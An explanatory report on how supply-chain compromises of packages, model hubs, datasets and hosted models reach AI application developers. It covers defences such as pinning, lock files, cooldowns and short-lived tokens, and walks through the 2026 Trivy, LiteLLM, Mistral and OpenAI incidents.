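# How compromises of AI infrastructure spread to downstream developers and end users

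## What does an AI application take from other organizations, and when?

An AI application is a program that uses a machine-learning model for part of its work, such as answering a question or sorting mail. Few developers write all the code, train the model and collect the data themselves. Most of it comes from other organizations, which in turn build on the work of others, and these suppliers make up the application's *supply chain*. Suppliers are *upstream* of anyone who uses their work, directly or through others, and those users are *downstream*. An *artifact* is any file that one party publishes and another uses.

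Attackers target supply chains because one upstream change can reach many people downstream without the attacker targeting each one. Ordinary software has the same weakness, but its supply chain consists mainly of open-source code. Applications built on large language models (LLMs) also depend on models and the datasets behind them, as *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) points out. Many also depend on a running service.

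### A support assistant and its suppliers

Suppose an online bicycle shop builds an assistant for customer support. A customer writes that an order has not arrived. A small model on the shop's own servers classifies the message as being about delivery, a refund or a repair. The program looks up the order, then sends the message and the order details to a large model that an AI lab runs on its own machines, and the large model drafts the reply. The shop will serve as the example throughout.

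The shop's developers write perhaps a few thousand lines of Python. The rest comes from PyPI, Python's public registry of packages, which are bundles of ready-made code. Each package the program needs is a *dependency*, and dependencies have dependencies of their own. If the shop installs a package for drawing charts, and that package needs another for arithmetic, the arithmetic package is a *transitive dependency*. Nobody at the shop chose it, but its code still runs on the shop's machines. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) mapped 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The applications' own lists contained 6,089 package versions, which brought in another 2,773.

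Packages arrive when they are installed, which at a company happens mostly in its *build pipeline*, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes its software. When a developer at the shop rewords the assistant's greeting, the pipeline starts with a clean machine, installs the packages, runs the tests and packs everything into a container image, a bundle from which any server can start the application. The image builds on a base image from yet another supplier. To upload the finished image, the pipeline needs a *credential*, a secret such as a password, token or key that lets its holder act as someone else. A thief with the shop's upload token could publish images in the shop's name.

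This makes installation risky. By default, pip, the standard installer for Python packages, does not check for tampering and may run code from the packages it installs, according to pip's *Secure installs*. A malicious package can therefore run code before anyone starts the assistant, on a machine that holds the shop's credentials.

The sorting model comes from Hugging Face, a *model hub* where companies, universities and hobbyists upload models for others to download. The download contains the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), a configuration file that describes how to assemble them, and sometimes the model's own code. The server typically downloads the model when it starts up. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the software fetches only what is missing from the server's local cache, so a new server downloads everything, while an old one may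 download nothing.

Models usually have dependencies of their own. In Ma and colleagues' collection, 42.8% of models relied on other models. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* traces one chain from ML-Mamba, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, to two models on Hugging Face and then to two datasets used to train them. Someone who installs ML-Mamba depends on those datasets much as the shop depends on its arithmetic package.

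The sorting model does not know the shop's topics at first, so the shop *fine-tunes* it, which means training it a little further on a few thousand labeled support messages. The shop can take such a dataset from the hub or buy one from a data vendor. The dataset arrives before each training run, perhaps twice a year, and the running assistant never uses it. But its influence stays in the model's weights even if the shop later deletes the dataset. Datasets are also the hardest component to identify from outside. Ma and colleagues found datasets named directly in only 308 of the 3,859 applications they examined. Packages were much easier to trace because developers list them in a standard file.

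The shop never receives the lab's large model itself. With every request, it sends the lab a customer's words and order details, and it receives a new answer.

The time when a component arrives also affects how long a problem lasts. If a package author withdraws a bad version at noon, an image that the shop built at eleven still contains it and keeps running until somebody rebuilds the image. A repair to the lab's hosted model reaches every customer at once, but so did the fault, and no customer could wait for others to try the faulty version first.

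### Three things that can travel downstream

A compromise may expose the shop to malicious code, altered model behavior, or the consequences of stolen secrets or data.

Malicious code runs on the shop's machines with the same permissions as the assistant. It might read the order database or copy the credentials in the build pipeline. Packages are the most obvious source, but some model files can also contain code, including those in pickle, the traditional format for weights. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes pickle as insecure and recommends a newer format called safetensors.

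Someone can alter a model's behavior without using malware. For example, they could tamper with the sorting model so that it files every complaint about one brand of brakes as spam. The software would still run as its developers wrote it, and a malware scanner would find nothing. A poisoned training dataset or a change to the lab's hosted model can have the same effect.

An intruder at the AI lab or the data vendor can steal secrets or data that the shop has entrusted to it, without sending anything harmful to the shop. The intruder might copy, for example, customers' messages and addresses, or the key with which the shop pays for the model. The harm comes from what the thief then knows or can do in the shop's name.

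One kind of compromise can lead to another, but the remedies differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* describes malware that collected credentials from the machines that installed it, and attackers can use such credentials to put malicious code into more packages. Reinstalling a clean package removes the malicious code, but the application's developer still has to cancel any stolen keys, and neither step repairs a model whose weights are wrong.

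| What the assistant takes | Who supplies it | When it arrives | What can come with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages and base image | Authors and publishers, through public registries | At installation, usually in the build pipeline | Malicious code, which can then steal secrets or alter the model |
| Model weights, configuration and code | Whoever uploaded the model, through a model hub | At start-up, if the server has no copy | Altered behavior; malicious code, if the format or the loading settings allow it |
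| Fine-tuning dataset | A data vendor, or an uploader on a hub | Before each training run | Altered behavior; stolen data, if the vendor holds the shop's messages |
| Answers from a hosted model | An AI lab | On every request | Altered behavior; stolen data, if an intruder reaches the lab's records |

### Making sure of the file

The basic way to detect a changed file is to compare its *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "world" gives one beginning 486ea462. A model file of many gigabytes also gets a 64-character hash, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different one. The shop can record the hash of the file it tested and compare it with the hash of whatever it downloads next month.

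*Pinning* means fixing a dependency or a model to one exact version, ideally by its hash. In the shop's list of packages, the line "FooProject == 1.2" fixes the version number, and adding the hash fixes the file. PyPI does not count a list of names and version numbers without hashes as a lock file, which is supposed to make every installation identical. If one package has a hash, pip by default requires hashes for all packages, including transitive dependencies, because an attacker would need only one unchecked package to get in.

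To detect tampering, the shop needs a hash that it recorded earlier and keeps itself. PyPI also sends a hash with each download link, which pip uses to catch files damaged in transit. That hash is of little use against tampering, since anyone able to replace the file on the server could presumably replace the hash too. Even the shop's own hash shows only that the file has not changed since the shop recorded it. If version 1.2 was already malicious when the shop pinned it, the shop will receive the same malicious file every time.

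A *signature* is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key or identity approved an exact file. The shop's build pipeline could sign each image it produces, and the shop could set its servers to start only images with that signature. A thief with only the upload token could then publish a false image, but the servers would not run it. A signature does not show that the approved file is harmless, a limitation that a later section discusses.

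### Names that point to something new tomorrow

Pinning is necessary mainly because the same name often refers to different files at different times. Publishers can change the files that names such as "latest" and "main" refer to without changing the names.

*Building best practices*, a guide from Docker, the company behind the most widely used container software, gives the example of a developer who requests the base image "alpine:3.21". Today that name may point to version 3.21.1, and three months later to 3.21.4, with no change to the developer's own files. Publishers do this so that people who rebuild their images get security fixes, but the same mechanism would also deliver a malicious image. The guide therefore describes pinning by digest, its word for the hash, but warns that looking up digests is tedious and that pinning gives up automatic security fixes. Developers who pin must regularly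 update their pins by hand or with a tool that proposes each change for approval.

A program that requests a model from Hugging Face without specifying a version gets the latest files on the "main" branch, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. Two of the shop's servers, one started on Monday and one on Thursday, can thus run different weights under the same model name. Requesting a tag such as "v1.0.0" doesn't reliably prevent this, because the model's owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, can attach the tag to other files. *B615*, a rule in the Python security checker Bandit, treats both "main" and tags as unsafe and accepts only a commit identifier, which refers to one fixed state of the files.

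Providers of hosted models can also change which model a name refers to. OpenAI introduced "chat-latest" on May 28, 2026, and pointed it at newer models on June 24, August 6 and October 7, according to its *Changelog*. The company recommends its numbered models for production use. A name's format doesn't reliably show whether it will keep referring to the same model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated version, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" refers to one fixed model.

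A fixed name guarantees less for a hosted model than for a file. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model's identifier, but the surrounding machinery, including safety filters and the software that routes requests, can change, which occasionally alters the model's behavior slightly. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. The models' names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to run their tests again. The shop could not have detected this repair, or a hostile change in the same place, by computing a hash, because it has no file to hash. A customer who pins a hosted model relies on the supplier's promise, which is temporary because companies retire old models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the dates.

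Many developers do not pin model versions. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi et al., 2026) reports the results of running an automated checker on 692 open-source projects that use LLMs. The checker found at least one call to a model without a pinned version in 381 of them (55%). The true share may be somewhat lower, because the checker reads one file at a time and misses versions set in other files. In a sample checked by hand, about 87% of its warnings of this type were correct.

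Developers also don't seem to look closely at where a model comes from. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tracked 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged, for instance because loading them could run hidden code. They found 3,757 of these models in the source code of 5,040 projects on GitHub. Developers had also fine-tuned flagged models into 419 new ones. One text classifier, distilbert-student, appeared in 449 projects and 82 public web applications, and 24 other models were derived from it.

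These counts are of mentions, not attacks. A flagged model does no harm until somebody loads it, and the most frequently mentioned one is a test model that projects use mainly in their build pipelines. Still, Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 1,156 Python files that use flagged models and found no check of the model's origin among the recurring patterns in the code. Their method identifies common patterns, so it could miss a rare check or one that a company performs elsewhere.

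### A breached supplier and a bad upload

News reports tend to use "supply-chain attack" for two different events. One is a breach, in which an intruder gets into a supplier that people already rely on. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its production infrastructure (Underhill, 2026, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*). In October attackers used stolen tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting programs to hosted models (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*).

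Nearly anyone can also publish on an open platform, so someone can abuse it without breaking into anything. A scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). Two user accounts had uploaded them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). PyPI receives some 700 to 800 new projects a day, and most malware there arrives the same way, as a new package, often with a name one typo away from a well-known one.

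A bad upload affects the shop only if the shop chooses it, so the shop can protect itself to a fair degree by taking models from publishers it knows and double-checking the name. This care does not help when an attacker breaches a trustworthy supplier that the shop already uses. The pin helps in that case, since a malicious new version does not match the hash that the shop recorded for the old one.

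## How does one stolen credential reach thousands of installations?

In March 2026 attackers took over the security scanner Trivy. Five days later they used a credential stolen through it to put malware into LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to hosted models. Developers and their build pipelines download LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week. PyPI accepted the stolen credential as LiteLLM's own, so the attackers did not have to break into PyPI or invent a misleading package name.

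### From a security scanner to PyPI

Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security, checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in build pipelines that also hold credentials. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline in late February and extracted a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced its credentials but missed some, and the attackers kept their access.

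On March 19 the attackers published a malicious version of the Trivy scanner, 0.69.4. They also tampered with trivy-action, a ready-made step that projects on GitHub add to their pipelines to run Trivy. Many projects request this step by a version tag, and the attackers redirected 76 of its 77 tags to their own code. They copied the author names, dates and descriptions of the original changes, so their own changes looked old. Their code stole credentials before running the normal scan, so developers saw the results they expected.

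The malicious scanner stayed available for about three hours and twenty minutes, and the altered trivy-action for about twelve hours. On March 22 the attackers, who still had access, published two more infected images on Docker Hub, the main public store of container images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) lists "latest" among the affected tags.

LiteLLM's pipeline also ran Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains how that exposed the publishing token. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, so it fetched the compromised one. Every step shared one environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries. The compromised scanner could therefore read those credentials, even though it did not need them.

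At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed by 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. In the first version, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, a server that passes on model requests for a whole team. The second version added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the shop would not have had to use LiteLLM after installing it. Running the tests, the next step in its pipeline, would have started Python and the malware with it.

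Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines) and any other secrets they found, and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. LiteLLM is a rewarding target because a company that runs it as a gateway keeps its most valuable AI keys there (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*).

The attackers used stolen credentials to get into further projects, as Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) documents. Between March 20 and 22 they released a worm on npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. It took npm tokens from infected machines, looked up which packages each token could publish, and published infected new versions of them, including 28 under one publisher's name. On March 23 the attackers altered tools from Checkmarx, another security company. On March 27 they published two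 malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone services. The malware in them encrypted the data it stole with the same key as the LiteLLM malware. PyPI traces both the LiteLLM and Telnyx releases to Trivy. Victims further downstream included the data vendor Mercor, which a later section covers.

### How long, and how many downloads?

The *exposure window* is the time between the publication of a malicious artifact and its removal. Published estimates of LiteLLM's window range from about 40 minutes, in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), to about three hours, in Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026). *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, whose engineer reported the malware, gives 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25, and counts 46,996 downloads in that time. PyPI reports a window of 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads.

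The shorter estimates of how long the malicious LiteLLM release was available cannot be right. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) includes the log of an engineer who downloaded it from PyPI at 11:58, half an hour after its supposed removal. PyPI received its first report at the same time, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. It quarantined the package, blocking further downloads, 1 hour and 12 minutes later, at about 13:11. The count of 46,996 downloads is probably accurate for the first 46 minutes, but it omits the remaining hour and three quarters.

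PyPI used its own count to estimate what share of installations were unpinned, meaning they took whatever version was newest. Downloads of 15 to 20 million a week are about 1,500 to 2,000 a minute, and PyPI used a middle value of about 1,700. At that rate, there would be some 258,000 downloads of all versions in 152 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 46% of that. The low and high weekly figures give 53% and 39%, so PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installations were unpinned.

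The estimate assumes that LiteLLM's traffic around midday on a Tuesday matched its weekly average, including nights and weekends. Using that average of 1,700 downloads a minute, the unpinned share comes to 60% for FutureSearch's 46 minutes and 40% for the rest of the window. Developers' habits can hardly have changed that much within an hour, so traffic probably varied. These numbers are only precise enough to put the unpinned share at about half.

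The number of downloads also differs from the number of victims. A pipeline that rebuilds ten times may download the package ten times, while a company that keeps its own copy may download it once for a hundred machines. Of the downloads FutureSearch counted, 14,532 were of version 1.82.7, which was harmless on machines that never loaded the proxy. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organizations.

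### Packages that let the bad versions in

The shop could also have installed LiteLLM indirectly, through another package that depends on it. In a public dataset of PyPI's records, FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency. At the time of the attack, 2,054 of them (88%) had version requirements that allowed a malicious release of LiteLLM.

| Rule for LiteLLM | Example | Packages | Allowed a malicious version? |
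|---|---|---|---|
| Any version | litellm | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum version only | litellm >= 1.80 | 1,388 | Yes |
| A maximum, but above 1.82 | litellm >= 1.0, < 2.0 | 383 | Yes |
| A maximum that excludes 1.82 | litellm >= 1.0, < 1.82 | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | litellm == 1.80.0 | 209 | No |

The 88% is based on what the rules permitted, so a package counts even if nobody installed it that morning. But FutureSearch counted only direct dependencies, so the total leaves out packages that depend on one of the 2,054, even though they were just as exposed.

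Library authors tend to accept a range of dependency versions so that their libraries can be installed together. If one library required exactly LiteLLM 1.80.0 and another exactly 1.81.3, no application could install both. Accepting a range leaves the choice of an exact version to whoever builds the application.

The engineer who discovered the malware had made that choice for his own project, which used LiteLLM 1.70.4. But his code editor automatically started a helper tool, and the tool's installer fetched fresh dependencies each time. It downloaded LiteLLM 1.82.8 at 10:58, six minutes after the upload.

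According to LiteLLM, people who had installed version 1.82.6 or earlier and did not upgrade that day were safe. Users of its official Docker image were also safe, because the image fixes the versions of its dependencies and did not take the new packages from PyPI. Anyone who had installed LiteLLM from its source code on GitHub was unaffected too, since the attackers uploaded the malware only to PyPI.

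### Lock files and waiting periods

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package in an application, including transitive dependencies. Developers generate it with a tool. When Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about supply-chain attacks, ran pip's new locking command on just two packages, it produced 519 lines. If the shop had made its lock file on March 20 and not updated it, its pipeline would have installed the old version of LiteLLM throughout the attack.

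A lock file's protection has gaps. It covers only the project it belongs to, so it did not protect the helper tool in the engineer's editor. A library's lock file does not protect people who install the library, because their installers choose dependency versions without using it. Every lock file also needs updating at some point, and an update at noon on March 24 would have brought in the malware.

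To avoid installing a malicious update, the shop can set a waiting period, or *cooldown*, so that its installer ignores any version less than, say, three days old. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions within three hours and the Telnyx versions within four, so an installer with a three-day cooldown would have skipped them all. pip has supported cooldowns since version 26.1, released in April 2026, and most popular JavaScript installers already did. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* (2026).

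Cooldowns, which delay the use of new releases, don't work on tags. The trivy-action tags were old, and the attackers had backdated their code, so nothing looked new. Only projects that had pinned trivy-action to a commit identifier were safe from the change.

PyPI had a similar weakness. A release can contain several files, such as builds for different versions of Python, and maintainers could add files years after publishing it. A thief with a publishing token could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version, and developers who had pinned only the version number might have received it. In July 2026 PyPI closed this gap by refusing new files for any release older than 14 days (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

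The ban on adding files to old releases was first discussed in 2024, but it stalled when projects that relied on late additions to support new versions of Python objected. PyPI then checked 15,000 popular packages and found that only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Those projects now have to publish a new version instead. The ban would not have prevented the March attack, because both malicious LiteLLM releases were new. PyPI also advises users not to rely on the ban yet, because they cannot check whether a particular release still accepts files.

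### What waiting costs

Critics of cooldowns point out that new versions often fix security holes. If the shop waits three days to install a fix, attackers have three more days to use the hole. The usual answer is to exempt security updates. PyPI recommends combining a cooldown with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities, and notes that Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, let security updates through by default. A developer can also lift the cooldown for a single installation. These exceptions work for fixes announced as security fixes. If a maintainer includes a fix in an ordinary release without announcing it, the cooldown delays it too. That delay is a real drawback, but it lasts only a few days and seems acceptable for a typical application. A team whose servers face the internet should watch the security notices of its main dependencies closely.

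A second objection is that somebody must install a new version first, so if everyone waited three days, the malware would surface three days later. The discovery of the LiteLLM malware lends this some support. Because of a bug, each Python process the malware launched ran the malware again, and the engineer's laptop froze under some 11,000 processes. He investigated with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, which at first attributed the freeze to a runaway program and only later found the malicious file. Without the bug, the discovery could have taken much longer.

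But an automated scanner can run a new package before any user does. The OpenSSF Package Analysis project, which tests packages for suspicious behavior, identified 1.82.8 as malicious at 11:15, according to GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026). That was 23 minutes after the upload and 43 minutes before the first report reached PyPI. Yet the package stayed online for almost two more hours, and the public database of malicious packages did not import the finding until March 26. There was a similar delay with the Telnyx package, which PyPI quarantined automatically based on reports from people it trusts, but only 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report.

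Scanners can also miss malware. When attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, Amazon's scanner recorded that it had found nothing harmful in the malicious version, eight days after the attack became public. The objection therefore holds for malware that scanners miss. A cooldown helps little against malware that waits a week before acting, but it helps a great deal against the kind of attack that struck LiteLLM and Telnyx, where other people found the malware within hours. Roughly half of LiteLLM's installations still take the newest version immediately, so it will be some time before everyone waits.

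### Tokens that expire

Downstream developers can defend themselves with cooldowns and lock files, and the package's maintainers can make the theft less useful. A traditional PyPI token works until somebody cancels it, so the attackers could take LiteLLM's token from the pipeline and use it whenever they chose. With PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, maintainers tell PyPI which automated workflow may publish their package. When that workflow runs, PyPI gives it a short-lived token, so the pipeline has no permanent token to steal.

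FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the March attack, since the attackers would also have had to take over the publishing workflow. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted it afterwards. LiteLLM also planned to run its security scans and its publishing in separate environments. If they share an environment, a malicious scanner might steal even a short-lived token before it expires.

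In October, attackers took over LiteLLM's release workflow. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how they obtained a GitHub token from the owner of LiteLLM's account, and then the tokens of two engineers. They pointed the release process at a malicious copy of the code, started it as one engineer and approved it as another. Normally a release needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish more often. With the owner's token, the attackers could probably have removed the rule anyway.

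LiteLLM's official pipeline then built and published the malicious version 1.107.0, which stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. This time the official Docker images were also infected, including the one tagged "latest", so users whom the image had protected in March were now exposed. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000.

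Expiring tokens are still worth having because they force an attacker to control the pipeline, which takes more work and leaves more traces. But they address only some of the ways attackers get in. Willison summarizes a survey by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda of 18 compromises of open-source projects in 2024 and 2025. About five began with stolen long-lived credentials, another five with phishing, and four with workflows that outsiders could trigger. In three cases, a maintainer had handed control to someone who proved untrustworthy.

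### After an infection

Suppose the shop's pipeline installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 at noon on March 24, and a developer reads the news that evening. Using pip to replace the package with a clean version would run the malware again, because pip is itself a Python program. The October attack used the same kind of startup file, and *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a notice on the Korean PyTorch forum, told users to remove the malicious files before reinstalling. Copies can also survive in an installer's cache or in a container image built that afternoon. The engineer at FutureSearch deleted the files from his laptop, but the package ran again when he next opened his editor.

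Stolen credentials keep working until somebody revokes them. In October, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz said this fitted a known kind of fraud, in which criminals run AI services on stolen accounts and leave the victims with the bill.

The March version of the malware also installed a background program that regularly checked a server for further instructions. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, the malware tried to spread to the other machines. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* therefore warns that removing the package is not enough, and that rebuilding the affected machines from a known clean state may be safest.

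Datadog recommends finding every laptop, server, container and pipeline run that installed a malicious version, and treating each as compromised unless the team can prove the malware never ran there. The team should then list everything those machines could reach. For the shop, that means the passwords and keys stored on the machines and any they could fetch from a central store: the database password, the cloud account, the key for the lab's model and the token for uploading container images. The shop has to *rotate* all of these, which means revoking the old credentials and issuing new ones.

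The shop should first deal with credentials that can publish code or change the pipeline, because a thief can use them to infect others. If the upload token was exposed, the shop should also check the images it has published since the infection, because it may be passing the compromise on to its users, as Trivy did to LiteLLM.

If the shop puts a new database password on a machine that is still infected, the malware can steal that one too. Trivy may also have had replacement credentials stolen in March. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the team replaced its credentials over several days instead of revoking them all at once. An attacker who still held one working token could have read the replacements as they arrived.

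LiteLLM's October breach also began with an unfinished key rotation. On May 27 someone at the company published a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but did not revoke this one. On October 10 the attackers used it to enter the tool, where they found the owner's GitHub token. Anyone at LiteLLM could have discovered the mistake before then by testing the old key.

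## What reaches customers when an AI lab is breached?

AI labs install packages from the same public registries as other developers, and in the spring of 2026 malicious packages reached machines at OpenAI and Mistral, a French lab. A compromise at a lab could spread to its customers by four routes: the packages the lab publishes for developers, its desktop and mobile apps, the customer data it or its contractors hold, and the hosted model itself.

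The known incidents got further along some routes to customers than others. Mistral's customers could download working malware for about three hours, and thieves copied the names and email addresses of OpenAI's customers from a contractor. Malware also reached the certificates that identify OpenAI's apps as genuine, but OpenAI found no sign of a fake app. Rogue employees at xAI changed a hosted model's instructions, but no outsider did so in any of the breaches described here.

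### The lab's own packages

Most labs offer a software development kit (SDK), a package that developers use to send requests to the lab's models. On May 11 and 12, 2026, malicious versions of Mistral's SDK appeared on the package registries npm and PyPI. Mistral (2026) attributed them to a worm that spread from TanStack, a compromised family of JavaScript packages. The company traced the problem to a developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure.

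| Registry | Package | Malicious versions | Did the malware work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | @mistralai/mistralai | 2.2.2, 2.2.3, 2.2.4 | No |
| npm | @mistralai/mistralai-azure | 1.7.1, 1.7.2, 1.7.3 | No |
| npm | @mistralai/mistralai-gcp | 1.7.1, 1.7.2, 1.7.3 | No |
| PyPI | mistralai | 2.4.6 | Yes, on Linux |

The npm versions went online after 22:00 UTC and came down after 01:00. The PyPI version went online after midnight and came down after 03:00, so each was available for roughly three hours.

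The malware in the npm versions could not run because its setup script referred to a file that did not exist. The PyPI version worked, and as soon as a program on Linux loaded the package, the malware downloaded a second program that stayed in the background and collected credentials. Most servers and build pipelines run Linux, so the shop's would have been vulnerable, but a developer's Mac would not. According to LiteLLM, the malware looked for cloud credentials, GitHub and pipeline tokens, and API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to services such as hosted models. On machines in certain regions, it also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file. Mistral's advisory gives no number of victims, so it is unclear how many customers lost credentials.

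Mistral used PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones. This did not prevent the attack because the attackers bypassed Mistral's release pipeline. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) notes that Mistral's code repository had no tag, commit or release run for version 2.4.6. Whoever uploaded it must have had another credential that PyPI accepted. A project that adopts short-lived tokens should therefore also cancel its old ones. A careful customer could have noticed the missing tag, since a release with no counterpart in the project's source code is suspicious.

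The attack did not affect LiteLLM, which sends requests to Mistral directly over the web without loading the SDK. The shop could do the same if it needs only one or two simple kinds of request. It would have to maintain a little more code of its own, but it would no longer have to trust the SDK or its dependencies.

The attackers also took source code. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that Mistral confirmed the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said they had not reached its core repositories, hosted services or user data. The attackers offered what they described as five gigabytes of internal code for up to $25,000. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that another offer appeared on a criminal forum on September 17, and that Mistral denied any intrusion. The code on sale looked much like the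 material from May, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026). Stolen source code does not directly affect the shop. It might later help someone find a weakness in the lab's systems, but that is speculation.

### Apps and their signing certificates

The shop's staff may also have a lab's apps on their own computers. macOS checks that a downloaded app is signed with a certificate that identifies the developer, and that it is *notarized*, meaning the developer submitted it to Apple, which scanned it for malware and approved it. A thief with OpenAI's certificate could sign malware so that it appeared to come from OpenAI.

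The certificate was first at risk on March 31, 2026, when the pipeline that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a popular JavaScript package, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, which had taken over the npm account of the package's maintainer. Like the projects that ran the altered trivy-action, OpenAI's pipeline relied on a movable tag instead of a commit identifier. It also had no minimum age for new packages. OpenAI thought it unlikely that the certificate had been stolen, based on when the malware ran and when the certificate entered the job. It replaced the certificate anyway and set May 8 as the date for revoking the old one.

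On May 13, five days later, OpenAI announced that the replacement was at risk too. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the TanStack malware had infected two employees' devices. The attackers used those devices to get into some of the internal code repositories the employees could open, and took a limited amount of credential material. Those repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's macOS, Windows, iOS and Android apps. OpenAI did not say whether the attackers had copied the certificates, but it replaced them all.

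Only Mac users needed to update to a version with the new signature, and they had to do so by June 12. OpenAI planned to revoke the old macOS certificate that day, after which macOS would block new downloads and launches of any app signed with it.

OpenAI could have revoked the certificate immediately, but macOS might then have blocked genuine apps for people who had not yet updated. OpenAI instead arranged for Apple to refuse to notarize new software signed with the old certificate, so macOS would block a fake app unless the user deliberately overrode the protection. OpenAI considered this sufficient for a month and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse. The delay seems reasonable for Mac users, although a scammer might still talk someone into overriding the block. Notarization is an Apple procedure, and OpenAI's notice describes no equivalent safeguard for Windows.

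Revocation can confuse users even with advance notice. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user reported finding OpenAI's coding app Codex in the trash and suspected a quarrel between the two companies. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios.

In May, OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or altered its software. It also found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no malware signed with its certificates. An outside forensics firm took part in the investigation. OpenAI checked all the software that Apple had notarized under the old certificates and found nothing unexpected. That check would have missed a fake app that was signed but never submitted to Apple, but macOS would block such an app by default, so the harm to Mac users was probably small.

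The second incident was avoidable. After the Axios incident, OpenAI began protecting the credentials in its pipeline more strictly, setting a minimum age for new packages, and installing software that checks where packages come from. It introduced these controls in phases, and six weeks later they had not reached the two devices. According to OpenAI, the new settings would have stopped the download.

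### Customer data at a contractor

Attackers can steal customers' data without breaking into the lab. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure activity on its website for developers. In November 2025, attackers used a fraudulent text message to get into Mixpanel, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 9 and gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data on November 25.

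OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what the attackers may have obtained about its API customers, the developers who send requests to its models:

- names and email addresses
- approximate location, down to the city
- browser, operating system and referring websites
- the identification numbers of users and organizations.

The attackers did not get prompts, answers, usage records, passwords, API keys or payment details. In December OpenAI clarified that the breach also affected ChatGPT users who had logged into the developer site or submitted a help center ticket.

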